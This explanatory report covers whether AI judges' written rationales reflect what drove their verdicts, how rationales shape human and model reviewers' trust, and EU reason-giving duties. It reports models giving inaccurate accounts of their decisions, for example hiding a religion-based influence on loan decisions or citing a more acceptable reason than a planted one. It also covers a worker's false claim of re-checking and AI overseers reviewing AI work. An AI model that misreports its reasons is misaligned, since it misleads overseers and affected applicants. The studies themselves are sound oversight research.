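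Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the rejection by calling the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem, but when it approved the other application, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion as a factor in either explanation. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

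Most of the listed biases are small, and about a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Models also reported some influences. In the hiring task, six of the seven cited an applicant's Spanish often enough that it didn't count as unreported. The seventh, QwQ-32B, usually didn't cite it, though better Spanish raised its acceptance rate by 4 percentage points.

If a judge produces a reasoning trace, that trace can also differ from the explanation that a reader sees. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the traces of three reasoning models. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a thought that the model should avoid Einstein. The reason given was either plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, or extreme, such as hatred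 of humans. Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected item appeared in over 99% of normal answers but in only 7% to 44% of answers after the insertion, so the traces clearly influenced the answers.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the planted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was extreme and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they usually gave a different and more acceptable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The rates may be somewhat higher among answers that really changed, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the question in all 30,000 runs, including those where the item was still on the list. The models were writing lists rather than judging, and their thoughts had been planted. But a judge that hides its trace and shows a short rationale has the same structure, so the rationale may omit something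 a developer could have read in the trace.

There is little evidence that whether a model explains itself before or after answering affects how well readers can predict its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had evaluators predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Explanations raised a weaker evaluator's accuracy by 30.2 points when the model reasoned before answering and by 31.5 points when it explained itself afterwards. For a stronger evaluator, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Part of these gains may reflect a greater willingness to guess, since the weaker evaluator's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5% on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

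A developer can test separately whether a cue, such as a label, affects the score directly or through the rationale. To test the direct effect, the developer gives the judge a fixed rationale, changes the label, and checks whether the score changes. To test the effect through the rationale, the developer keeps the label fixed and substitutes the rationale that the judge wrote under the other label. If the score changes only in the second test, removing the label before the judge writes its rationale should be enough. If the score changes in the first test, the label must also be absent when the judge gives its score.

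### Testimony and argument

A reader can treat a rationale as *testimony*, an account of what produced the verdict, or as an *argument*, a set of reasons to think the verdict is right. "The test covers refunds to expired cards, and the specification requires those refunds" can serve as either, but the two uses need different evidence.

If the judge really gave a 3 because the label named a cheap model, the rationale is a false account of how it decided. The rationale may still be a good argument, because the judge's real reason doesn't affect what the test covers or what the specification requires. In the same way, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

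This is why agreement with experts doesn't establish faithfulness. The earlier comparisons of judges' reasons with human or reference reasons measured whether the judges gave good arguments, but a judge could make every point an expert made and still have based its decision on a label.

Checking the facts in an argument protects a reader much less when the verdict depends on weighing several considerations than when one fact decides the case. In the loan example, the debt ratio was the same in both applications, so a reader who checked it would have found both rationales accurate. The unreported influence affected how much weight the model gave the ratio, which the reader could not check in any document. In such cases, the reader can ask whether the same facts would support the opposite verdict equally well. If they would, the rationale gives little reason to accept the verdict.

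The table sorts the main uses of a rationale by whether they survive when it is unfaithful.

| Use | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Checking a cited fact about the agent's action | Yes |
| Finding a fault in the agent's work and repairing it | Yes, if the fault is real |
| Keeping an argument on file for someone to dispute later | Yes, if the log also keeps the evidence |
| Learning whether a cue influenced the judge | No, so the developer has to change the cue and compare verdicts |
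| Repairing the judge | Only as a guess to test |
| Predicting the next verdict | Partly |

When a developer is repairing the judge, an unfaithful rationale wastes some time but does little lasting harm, as long as the developer reruns the case to test the stated reason. It does more harm when people find no sign of bias in the stated reasons and so look no further. If a cue appears in none of 1,000 rationales, that is almost no evidence that the judge ignored it, as the results for dates show.

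Prediction is the hardest use to classify. Mayne and colleagues tested it on 18 models, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models had to predict how the first would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

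G = (A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>),

where A is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, G would be 9/30, or 30%. The actual values ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from every model helped.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations are partly faithful, but their control supports a weaker version of the claim. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, G fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell less for the other families. A model's own explanation thus contains something that another model's lacks. But the other model's explanation still provides roughly nine tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to the process that produced the original answer. Most of the predictive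 value seems to come from the argument itself, since someone who knows a good case for an answer can often guess which changes would undermine it.

Such predictions are likely to fail when the next case differs in a factor that the rationale leaves out. For ten of the models, between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. A supervisor who expects the coding agent's judge to protect every refund test could be similarly wrong the first time a proposal carries the name of an expensive model.

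## What rationales do to the trust of people and models who read them

People are more likely to accept a verdict when they also see the judge's reasons for it, whether the verdict is right or wrong. In the most detailed experiment, the benefit of accepting more right verdicts and the harm of accepting more wrong ones roughly cancelled out. Readers did best when they saw the judge's quotations from its sources, without its reasons or its verdict. Some language models instead reject more correct work after reading a long account of careful checking.

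### Why fluent text earns trust

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is confidence in a system, which can come from familiarity or apparent competence. Reliance is dependence on a system because it performs consistently and people can verify its outputs. A rationale can increase trust without giving people any reason to rely on the judge. An engineer who reads a clear rationale for keeping the refund test may feel more certain that it should stay, even though the judge is wrong as often as before.

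*Under-reliance* is the opposite of over-reliance. It means rejecting or ignoring a correct verdict that would have put the reader right. A change in what readers see usually affects both mistakes. A reader's overall accuracy is

A = p a<sub>R</sub> + (1 − p) a<sub>W</sub>,

where p is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, a<sub>R</sub> is the reader's accuracy on the items the judge gets right, and a<sub>W</sub> is the reader's accuracy on the items it gets wrong. A persuasive rationale raises a<sub>R</sub> and lowers a<sub>W</sub>, so whether it helps depends on p.

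*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes four habits that lead people to accept suggestions they should have questioned: saving mental effort, relying on shortcuts, letting a source's apparent competence outweigh their own assessment, and assuming that a system's output follows some logic. Fluent writing probably encourages all four. A person who writes clearly about a payment system usually understands it, so clear writing is a fairly good sign of human competence. A language model can write just as clearly about a system it has misunderstood, but readers still judge its competence by the writing. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people who read long explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

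Beck and colleagues also tested what makes reviewers careless by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed at least a week earlier. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

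The result for attitudes may partly reflect other differences between sceptics and enthusiasts, but the extra work was randomly assigned. That effect suggests that a review form will increase over-reliance if engineers can approve a verdict with one click but must write a paragraph to override it.

### Evidence, reasons and verdicts compared

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared a judge's verdict alone with the same verdict and its reasons. The experiments on critiques hadn't made this comparison. The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It assessed 1,918 single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, and trained raters supplied the reference labels.

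The judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave its verdicts. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the judge's confidence.

The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average crowdworker without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the judge was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the judge raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences. A developer who sends uncertain cases to people this way must decide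 what to show them, given that the judge is unusually likely to be wrong on those cases.

To compare displays, the researchers divided crowdworkers into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each. One group worked without help. The other nine saw different selections from the judge's output:

- **Search results.** The judge's queries, with links and short extracts.
- **Evidence.** The quotations the judge had selected, always together with the search results.
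- **Reasoning.** A list of the sentence's claims, with an explanation of whether each was accurate.
- **Verdicts.** The judge's labels for the sentence and, where the display listed them, for the separate claims.
- **Confidence.** A percentage, also described as low, medium or high.

One of the nine groups saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. The researchers warned all groups given help that the material could be misleading.

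Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, raising it from 67.3% to 73.3%. The paper gives the starting figure as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% is consistent with its separate results for right and wrong verdicts. The table compares search results with quotations to a display that added the judge's reasoning and verdicts. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

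| What readers saw | Accuracy where the judge was right | Accuracy where the judge was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Readers who saw the judge's reasoning and verdicts followed the judge more closely, whether it was right or wrong. They scored about 15 points higher than people who had no help where the judge was right, and about 16 points lower where it was wrong. Quotations alone helped less where the judge was right but did no harm where it was wrong, perhaps because a good source is still useful when the judge has misread it.

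Showing readers the verdict with evidence and reasoning caused significant over-reliance, and so did showing it with a confidence score. The verdict alone did not. Reasoning without a verdict didn't either, but that is weak evidence that it is safe. The estimates for the displays without verdicts and the one with only a verdict correspond to losses of up to about 8 points where the judge was wrong, and groups of this size could easily miss a real loss. Reasoning can also reveal the verdict, because a reader who sees that several sources confirm a claim can infer that the judge labeled it "accurate".

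If readers' accuracy in the table stayed the same as p changed, the formula for a reader's accuracy implies that showing reasoning and verdicts would beat showing quotations alone only when the judge was right on more than about 74% of the items. Above about 76%, the judge alone would be more accurate than an individual reader with either display, so showing everything would be best only between those two figures. These thresholds are rough, because readers' accuracy would change on easier items and a majority vote would do better than one reader. But the problem is general, because readers gain most from being persuaded when the judge is reliable enough to need little review.

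The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from adding reasoning and verdicts. If none of the nine displays had a real effect, the chance of at least one p-value as low as the 0.023 for quotations would be up to about one in five. The harm where the judge was wrong had a p-value below 0.001, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

A follow-up with 264 people found some evidence that quotations help. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when a majority vote of readers with quotations was used for the 280 sentences and the judge's verdicts for the rest, compared with 89.3% for readers without help. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

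In the last round, with about 470 people per group, participants without help reached 74.1% accuracy on the 280 sentences. For these more practised readers, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Developers therefore can't assume a display that helps new reviewers will also help experienced ones.

The display with reasoning and verdicts still caused over-reliance even when the researchers offered to double participants' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Participants also took longer with every display than with none, and the displays with quotations were among the slower ones.

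### Checking that only adds confidence

Readers who check a rationale can still become more certain of a wrong verdict. A reader who has seen the verdict may already believe it, and people tend to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe, which is called *confirmation bias*.

Recchia and colleagues studied this in a second experiment, which gave people much more time than the one described earlier. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on much the same subjects. Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They gave a new estimate after reading GPT-4's answer and argument, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

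After their research, participants were on average even more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group of 39 people who could earn $15 for each correct answer. About half of all participants received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

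Ten more people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of the ten did better than all 106 main participants, and two did worse than almost all of the main participants. Because this group was small and wasn't part of the random assignment, the experiment can't show how much of the growing confidence came from seeing the answer first. Some of it may have come from sources that would have misled people even if they hadn't seen the answer.

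Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. When a reader confirms a fact, the odds that the verdict is right should become

new odds = old odds × P(fact | verdict right) / P(fact | verdict wrong).

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1, that the judge was right to reject the deletion of the refund test. The engineer then confirms that the test covers refunds to expired cards. The verdict depends on whether the requirement is still in force, and the test would cover those refunds either way, so the odds should hardly change. If the engineer instead treats this fact as three times as likely if the verdict is right as if it is wrong, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the engineer becomes overconfident after checking a true claim.

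Reading arguments for both answers can make people more cautious about accepting a model's answer. In the earlier experiment, talking to the model raised the odds that participants gave to its answer about fivefold on average, but only about threefold for those who had first read arguments for both answers. This caution helped when the model was wrong, but their final probabilities were somewhat less accurate overall because the model was usually right.

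The debate display at Google DeepMind caused no over-reliance, but it had a similar drawback in that it didn't help readers where the judge was right. It was twice as long as the next longest display, so many readers may have ignored it. A short statement of the best case against the verdict would be easier to use than two full rationales.

### Showing reasons only when trust is low

If reasons mainly push readers toward the verdict, they should be most useful to readers who would otherwise ignore it. To test this, Srinivasan and Thomason had people with at least an undergraduate degree answer school science questions and had doctors diagnose synthetic patients. On each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

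Doctors' trust was closely related to whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. When they had first given a different answer from the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then compared three conditions, with 30 lay participants or 20 doctors in each. Some participants never saw an argument for the AI's answer, some always saw one, and some saw one only when their last trust rating was below 5. When trust was low, the selective arguments reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% compared with no arguments, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. Showing an argument every time did not bring similar improvements and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

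When people's trust in the AI was above 8, showing them reasons it might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Making people wait 10 seconds before accepting the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, and it required no text to write or read.

A test with a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results. Participants saw an argument for the model's answer when their trust was low, and an argument for the other answer, if the model had generated one, when their trust was high. When trust was low or high, they made the right decision 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a group that saw neither argument.

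These effects may not come entirely from the arguments. In the test of supporting arguments, participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so the pause may have helped. The main comparisons also cover only moments when trust was low or high. Trust changed during the experiment, so those moments may have involved different people and problems in each condition.

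The method would be hard to apply to the coding agent's judge. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas an engineer may not find out for months whether a deletion was harmful. A developer would also have to know how much each engineer trusts the judge. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from each session's history, but their best estimate correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.5.

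A simpler rule would be to show engineers the judge's reasons when they are about to override its verdict, and the case against the verdict when they are about to accept it after only a few seconds. The researchers didn't test this rule. Any such system could also be used to steer readers, and the researchers recommend telling people that the system is modelling their trust.

### When the reader is another model

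Sometimes only a model may read a judge's rationale, for example when a second model reviews the judge's verdicts. The earlier finding that plausible explanations sway multimodal judges suggests that such a reviewer might be too trusting, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that some models become too suspicious.

Five models acted as overseers, which accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations from an AI worker. In one of the 19 tasks, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a low price. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, a set of real customer reviews and the worker's recommendation, which either met all the requirements or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, the reviews always included one that revealed it.

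Chen and colleagues varied how much the worker wrote about its checking. The overseer saw either no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of each requirement, or a walkthrough with an added claim to have re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that added claim was false. They also varied whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. They ran each combination three times and obtained 4,551 usable judgements.

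To analyse the results, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well an overseer can tell good work from bad from how readily it rejects work. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures the first, and the *decision criterion*, c, measures the second. If H is the share of flawed work that the overseer rejects and F is the share of correct work that it rejects, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

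where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A negative c means that the overseer tends to reject.

Suppose one overseer rejects 95% of flawed work and 20% of correct work, and another rejects 99% and 44%. Both can tell good work from bad about equally well, with a sensitivity of about 2.5, but the second rejects more readily, with a criterion of −1.1 compared with −0.4 for the first. On equal amounts of good and bad work, the first is right 87.5% of the time and the second 77.5%. The developer should therefore make the second overseer less ready to reject before paying for a more capable model.

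In the audit, the overseer caught 99.3% of flawed recommendations with no account and 100% with the longest. In 98% of these cases, it also named the requirement that the recommendation violated. But three of the five models rejected many more correct recommendations when the account was longer. The table gives the share of correct recommendations each model rejected, first with no account and then with the longest.

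| Overseer | Reviews without labels | Reviews with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear change |

With only 19 tasks, the changes for the two Claude models could be due to chance. Across all five models, with unlabelled reviews, average accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while sensitivity, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad, stayed roughly constant. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning the overseers rejected more of both. For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, a detailed account led to about 105 more wrong rejections and 7 fewer missed errors than no account. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

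Without labels, the overseer complained in about 60% of the wrong rejections that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels removed this complaint, but longer accounts still increased wrong rejections in the same three models. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed a particular requirement. A longer account makes more claims that an overseer can try and fail to confirm, which may be why it raises suspicion.

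A developer can't always find these mistakes by looking for low confidence. When Qwen3 Next wrongly rejected a recommendation, its average stated confidence was 94.4 out of 100, almost the same as the 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected one, so a confidence threshold might catch its mistakes.

Despite the high detection rate, a false claim of careful checking might still mislead models when the evidence is missing or buried in a long file. In the audit, each recommendation had at most one violation, and the evidence against it was always visible. The audit also doesn't show that models are more suspicious than people, because it had no human participants, and readers in the Google DeepMind experiment had much harder sentences and sometimes poor evidence.

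Applying the audit to judges' rationales is an inference, because the accounts came from the worker whose output the overseer was checking, and the worker always argued for accepting the recommendation. A judge's rationale for *approving* an action is fairly similar, so a long one could plausibly make a second model more likely to object. A rationale for *rejecting* an action makes the opposite case and often identifies a specific fault, and the audit doesn't show how an overseer would respond to that.

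A developer can test this by giving the second model some verdicts known to be right and others known to be wrong, each with and without the rationale. They should count wrong rejections and missed errors separately, because a single accuracy figure can't show whether the rationale changed the model's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones or its readiness to reject them. If the rationale only makes the model more suspicious, the developer can leave it out and pass on just the quotations, each labelled with its source file and version.

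### What to show first

When a person has to decide an uncertain case, the research best supports showing them the judge's evidence without its reasons or verdict. The coding agent's supervisor would see the refund test, the relevant lines of the specification and any later changes to them, and would decide whether to allow the deletion. The supervisor would see the judge's score of 3 and its reasons only after deciding. If the supervisor and the judge disagree, the reasons may point to something the supervisor missed. This order goes beyond the Google DeepMind results, since the researchers didn't test showing the verdict after the reader had decided.

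The judge still influences a supervisor who sees only the evidence, because it selects the quotations and may leave out something important, as with evidence locking. The supervisor therefore needs a way to search the project. A program could also add every later change to a quoted passage without relying on the judge.

Some verdicts, such as forecasts, have no decisive evidence behind them. For these, the judge's reasons may be the most useful thing it can offer, and the experiments on opposing arguments support showing them with a short case against the verdict. Showing the verdict alone is better suited to cases where the judge is clearly more accurate than its readers. A supervisor can usually let those verdicts stand and spend the time on cases where the judge is unsure.

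## When reasons are owed to affected people and regulators

An agency that refuses someone a home may owe that person its reasons, even if writing them down doesn't make its decisions more accurate. Some laws make this a duty, but they mostly require records of the decision and someone accountable for it, which a judge's rationale can't provide on its own. A rationale can also give a true reason for a refusal but still leave the applicant with advice that won't work.

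### Why a decision-maker might owe reasons

Suppose a judge rejects a family's application for public housing. If the family receives only the word "denied", they can't tell whether to correct a figure, send a missing document or argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. With a reason, they can contest the verdict. A successful appeal corrects a decision, so this benefit is partly about accuracy, although the judge's own accuracy figures won't include it. The stronger claim is that the agency owes a reason even to a family whose appeal would fail, because people should be able to see whether an official refused them on grounds the rules allow.

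Another argument, from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995), is that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. "Denied because the family's assets exceed $100,000" applies to every family with assets above that figure. An agency that gives this reason therefore commits itself, at least provisionally, to refusing those families too. It can make an exception, but must then explain how the new case differs. Without a reason, nobody can say which cases are alike. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, called the maxim "treat like cases alike" almost empty unless something specifies what counts as likeness.

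Reasons can also show who is responsible. An official who signs a letter stands behind its grounds and can be asked about them later.

Critics doubt that reasons are always worth giving. *Within the Sound of Silence* argues that putting an assessment of a witness's credibility into words might distort it, much as explanations narrowed the spread of judges' scores in the experiments described earlier. Sherwin (2006) explains that Schauer himself saw a danger in letting courts make general rules while deciding particular disputes, because the case in front of them can bias the rule. *Reason-Giving in Court Practice* reports fieldwork in a French administrative court, where the reasons judges gave in immigration cases often fell short of the democratic ideal that theorists claim for them. Cohen (2010), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, observes that lawyers now treat reason-giving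 as inseparable from the rule of law, and asks whether the connection is necessary.

The argument about commitment is the hardest of these to apply to a language model. A model judge starts each case with no memory of the last, so its rationale about one family doesn't affect the next verdict unless the developer puts it in the prompt. The agency has to create the commitment itself. It could record the number of the rule each verdict relied on, which is more useful here than a paragraph of reasons, and have a program look for families with the same facts but different verdicts.

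Even human institutions find such commitments hard to keep. In an essay in *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a memorial issue for Schauer, Mark Tushnet considers a court that gives officials a fixed rule because they make fewer mistakes with it than with their own judgement. Eventually the rule produces a result the court thinks is wrong. If the court makes an exception, officials will make more by analogy, until the rule constrains hardly anyone. If it doesn't, it has to uphold a decision it believes is mistaken. Tushnet thinks using rules this way is sound in theory but probably unsustainable, because few judges have the nerve to keep upholding such decisions.

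An agency that adds an exception to its judge's prompt every time someone complains faces the same problem. But unlike Tushnet's court, which has no experience of how officials will apply a new exception, the agency can test one. For about $3 at the prices used earlier, it can run a score-only judge with the exception on 1,000 past applications and see which verdicts change.

The argument from responsibility gives little support to generated text. A first-person rationale may even suggest that the model is responsible, although nobody can question or dismiss the model. Giving the family the name of an official and a way to reach that person would help them more.

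A person who receives reasons may want to know what influenced the decision as well as the case for it. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon (2017) distinguishes a narrow idea of candour, in which judges must not write what they believe is false or misleading, from a broader one, in which they should also disclose weaknesses in their reasoning and perhaps the motives behind it. A rationale can help the family dispute a fact or the meaning of a rule. If the family suspects that their surname affected the verdict, they need the results of a test that changed the surname, because rationales often omit such influences.

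### Accuracy instead of reasons

In medicine, insisting on reasons can lead to deaths. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century, and have prescribed lithium for half a century, without knowing how these drugs worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

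London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he wants hospitals to keep auditing it. He argues that these checks also protect people from arbitrary power, since people can see that a system does its task better than the alternatives even when nobody can explain how.

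A common reply is the case of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Its developers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct this pattern. London answers that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, but that it would be a mistake to use its prediction to decide who needs that care. He would prevent this by approving the system only for the task on which it was tested.

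His argument has little force against a rationale that leaves accuracy unchanged, because no patient gets a worse diagnosis. It matters mainly because the money spent on rationales could buy a more accurate judge. It also works best where events eventually show which verdict was right, as when a patient turns out to have a disease. But when a judge decides whether a post breaks a platform's harassment rule, the right verdict is the one that the rule and the facts best support. An auditor can't check that verdict without considering reasons, whether the judge or someone else writes them.

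It also matters whether a person stands between the system and the patient. In a 2025 review of this debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Another objection, made in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019), is that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other, perhaps because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. Officials can give everyday reasons, citing facts and aims, but can't describe what happened in their brains. The paper argues that everyday reasons should usually be enough from machines too. In practice, humans are often held to an even lower standard. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) notes that many court decisions come without detailed reasons, or without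 any.

This is a good argument against rejecting a judge merely because nobody can trace its computations. But it doesn't excuse an agency from giving the ordinary reasons a human official would have had to give. If housing officers must explain refusals, applicants should get no less of an explanation when a judge replaces those officers.

There are also reasons to hold judges to a different standard than officials. A judge's bias can affect every application in the country, while an officer's odd habit affects only the cases that officer handles. But an agency can give a judge the same application twice with one fact changed, which doesn't work with an officer who remembers the first version. It could therefore be fair to accept a weaker account of how the judge decided and require test results that nobody could get from a human.

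### What European law requires

The table lists three duties in EU law that might seem to require a rationale. The first comes from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other hosting services, and the other two come from the AI Act. An AI system is *high-risk* under the AI Act if it is used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

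| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service that restricts a user's content, payments or account must give that user a statement of reasons | 17 February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
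| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can obtain an explanation from the organisation that based it on a high-risk system | Probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 12 contains one of those duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed, because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act, whose original starting date was 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

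**Article 17 of the Digital Services Act** comes closest to requiring a rationale. It applies when a service acts because it considers content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must be clear and specific, and must contain at least:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances that the service relied on;
- any use of automated means in reaching the decision;
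- the law or contractual term in question, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

A judge's rationale could supply the part of a statement of reasons that explains why the content breaks the rule. The service can fill in most of the rest from its logs and a standard form, but the facts behind the decision are harder to supply. If the user's dialect influenced the judge's decision and the rationale mentions only an insult, the statement doesn't describe the decision accurately.

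A score-only judge might be enough in simple cases, such as a post containing a prohibited link. If the judge checks each rule separately, a program can name the broken rule and quote the link. A dispute over whether a remark was sarcastic probably needs an explanation written for that remark. When a user complains to an online platform, Article 20 generally requires the platform to decide under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone, so it also needs people who can review the judge's verdict.

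Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs, not written reasons. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. A judge that gives only scores could meet this duty by recording its inputs, version and verdicts, and rationales without a log would not be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the minimum contents of the log include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but not a rationale. Other articles require organisations to keep the logs for at least six months.

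A good reason to make such records compulsory is that people may avoid collecting useful information if others could obtain it and use it against them, as John Allenbach and Richard Zeckhauser show in another essay in *In Tribute*. A company that fears lawsuits might choose a score-only judge, or delete its rationales, so that an applicant's lawyer has less to find. A duty to keep basic logs limits this, but under Article 12 alone the company could still do without rationales.

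Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to obtain from the organisation that used an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose an AI judge scores a benefit application 3 out of 10, and an officer then reads the applicant's bank statements and refuses the application. The judge's rationale may explain the score, but it doesn't show how much weight the officer gave the score or what the officer found in the statements. The agency needs a record of both, and someone who can explain them. If the officer simply adopted the judge's reasons, the rationale could provide most of the main elements, but the agency would still have to disclose that the officer did so.

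### True reasons that don't help the applicant

A statement of reasons can be correct and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. When asked to explain the denial, Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

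Arunkumar V tested how common this is with seven sets of rules, four for access to software and three for American benefits. A program applied the rules, so the reasons for each denial were known exactly. Twenty language models then wrote explanations, and another model listed the facts each explanation cited.

An explanation gives *recourse* if changing some or all of the facts it cites could reverse the denial, without the person having to ask for something else. Let x be the application, Δ the cited facts that the person may change, and D the decision. There is recourse when

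D(y) = allow for some y that differs from x only in Δ.

A *reason* is a minimal set of facts that is enough by itself for a denial. Δ gives recourse exactly when it contains at least one fact from every reason, because any reason it misses would still cause a denial. In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so citing the assets alone does not give recourse, but citing both does.

For denials with several reasons, the share of explanations that named a true reason ranged from 74% to 97%, depending on the model. The share that gave recourse ranged from 23% to 99%. Gemma-3-12B named a true reason 88% of the time but gave recourse only 23% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 96% and 99%. (Recourse can be the higher figure because an explanation may cite one fact from every reason without stating any reason in full.)

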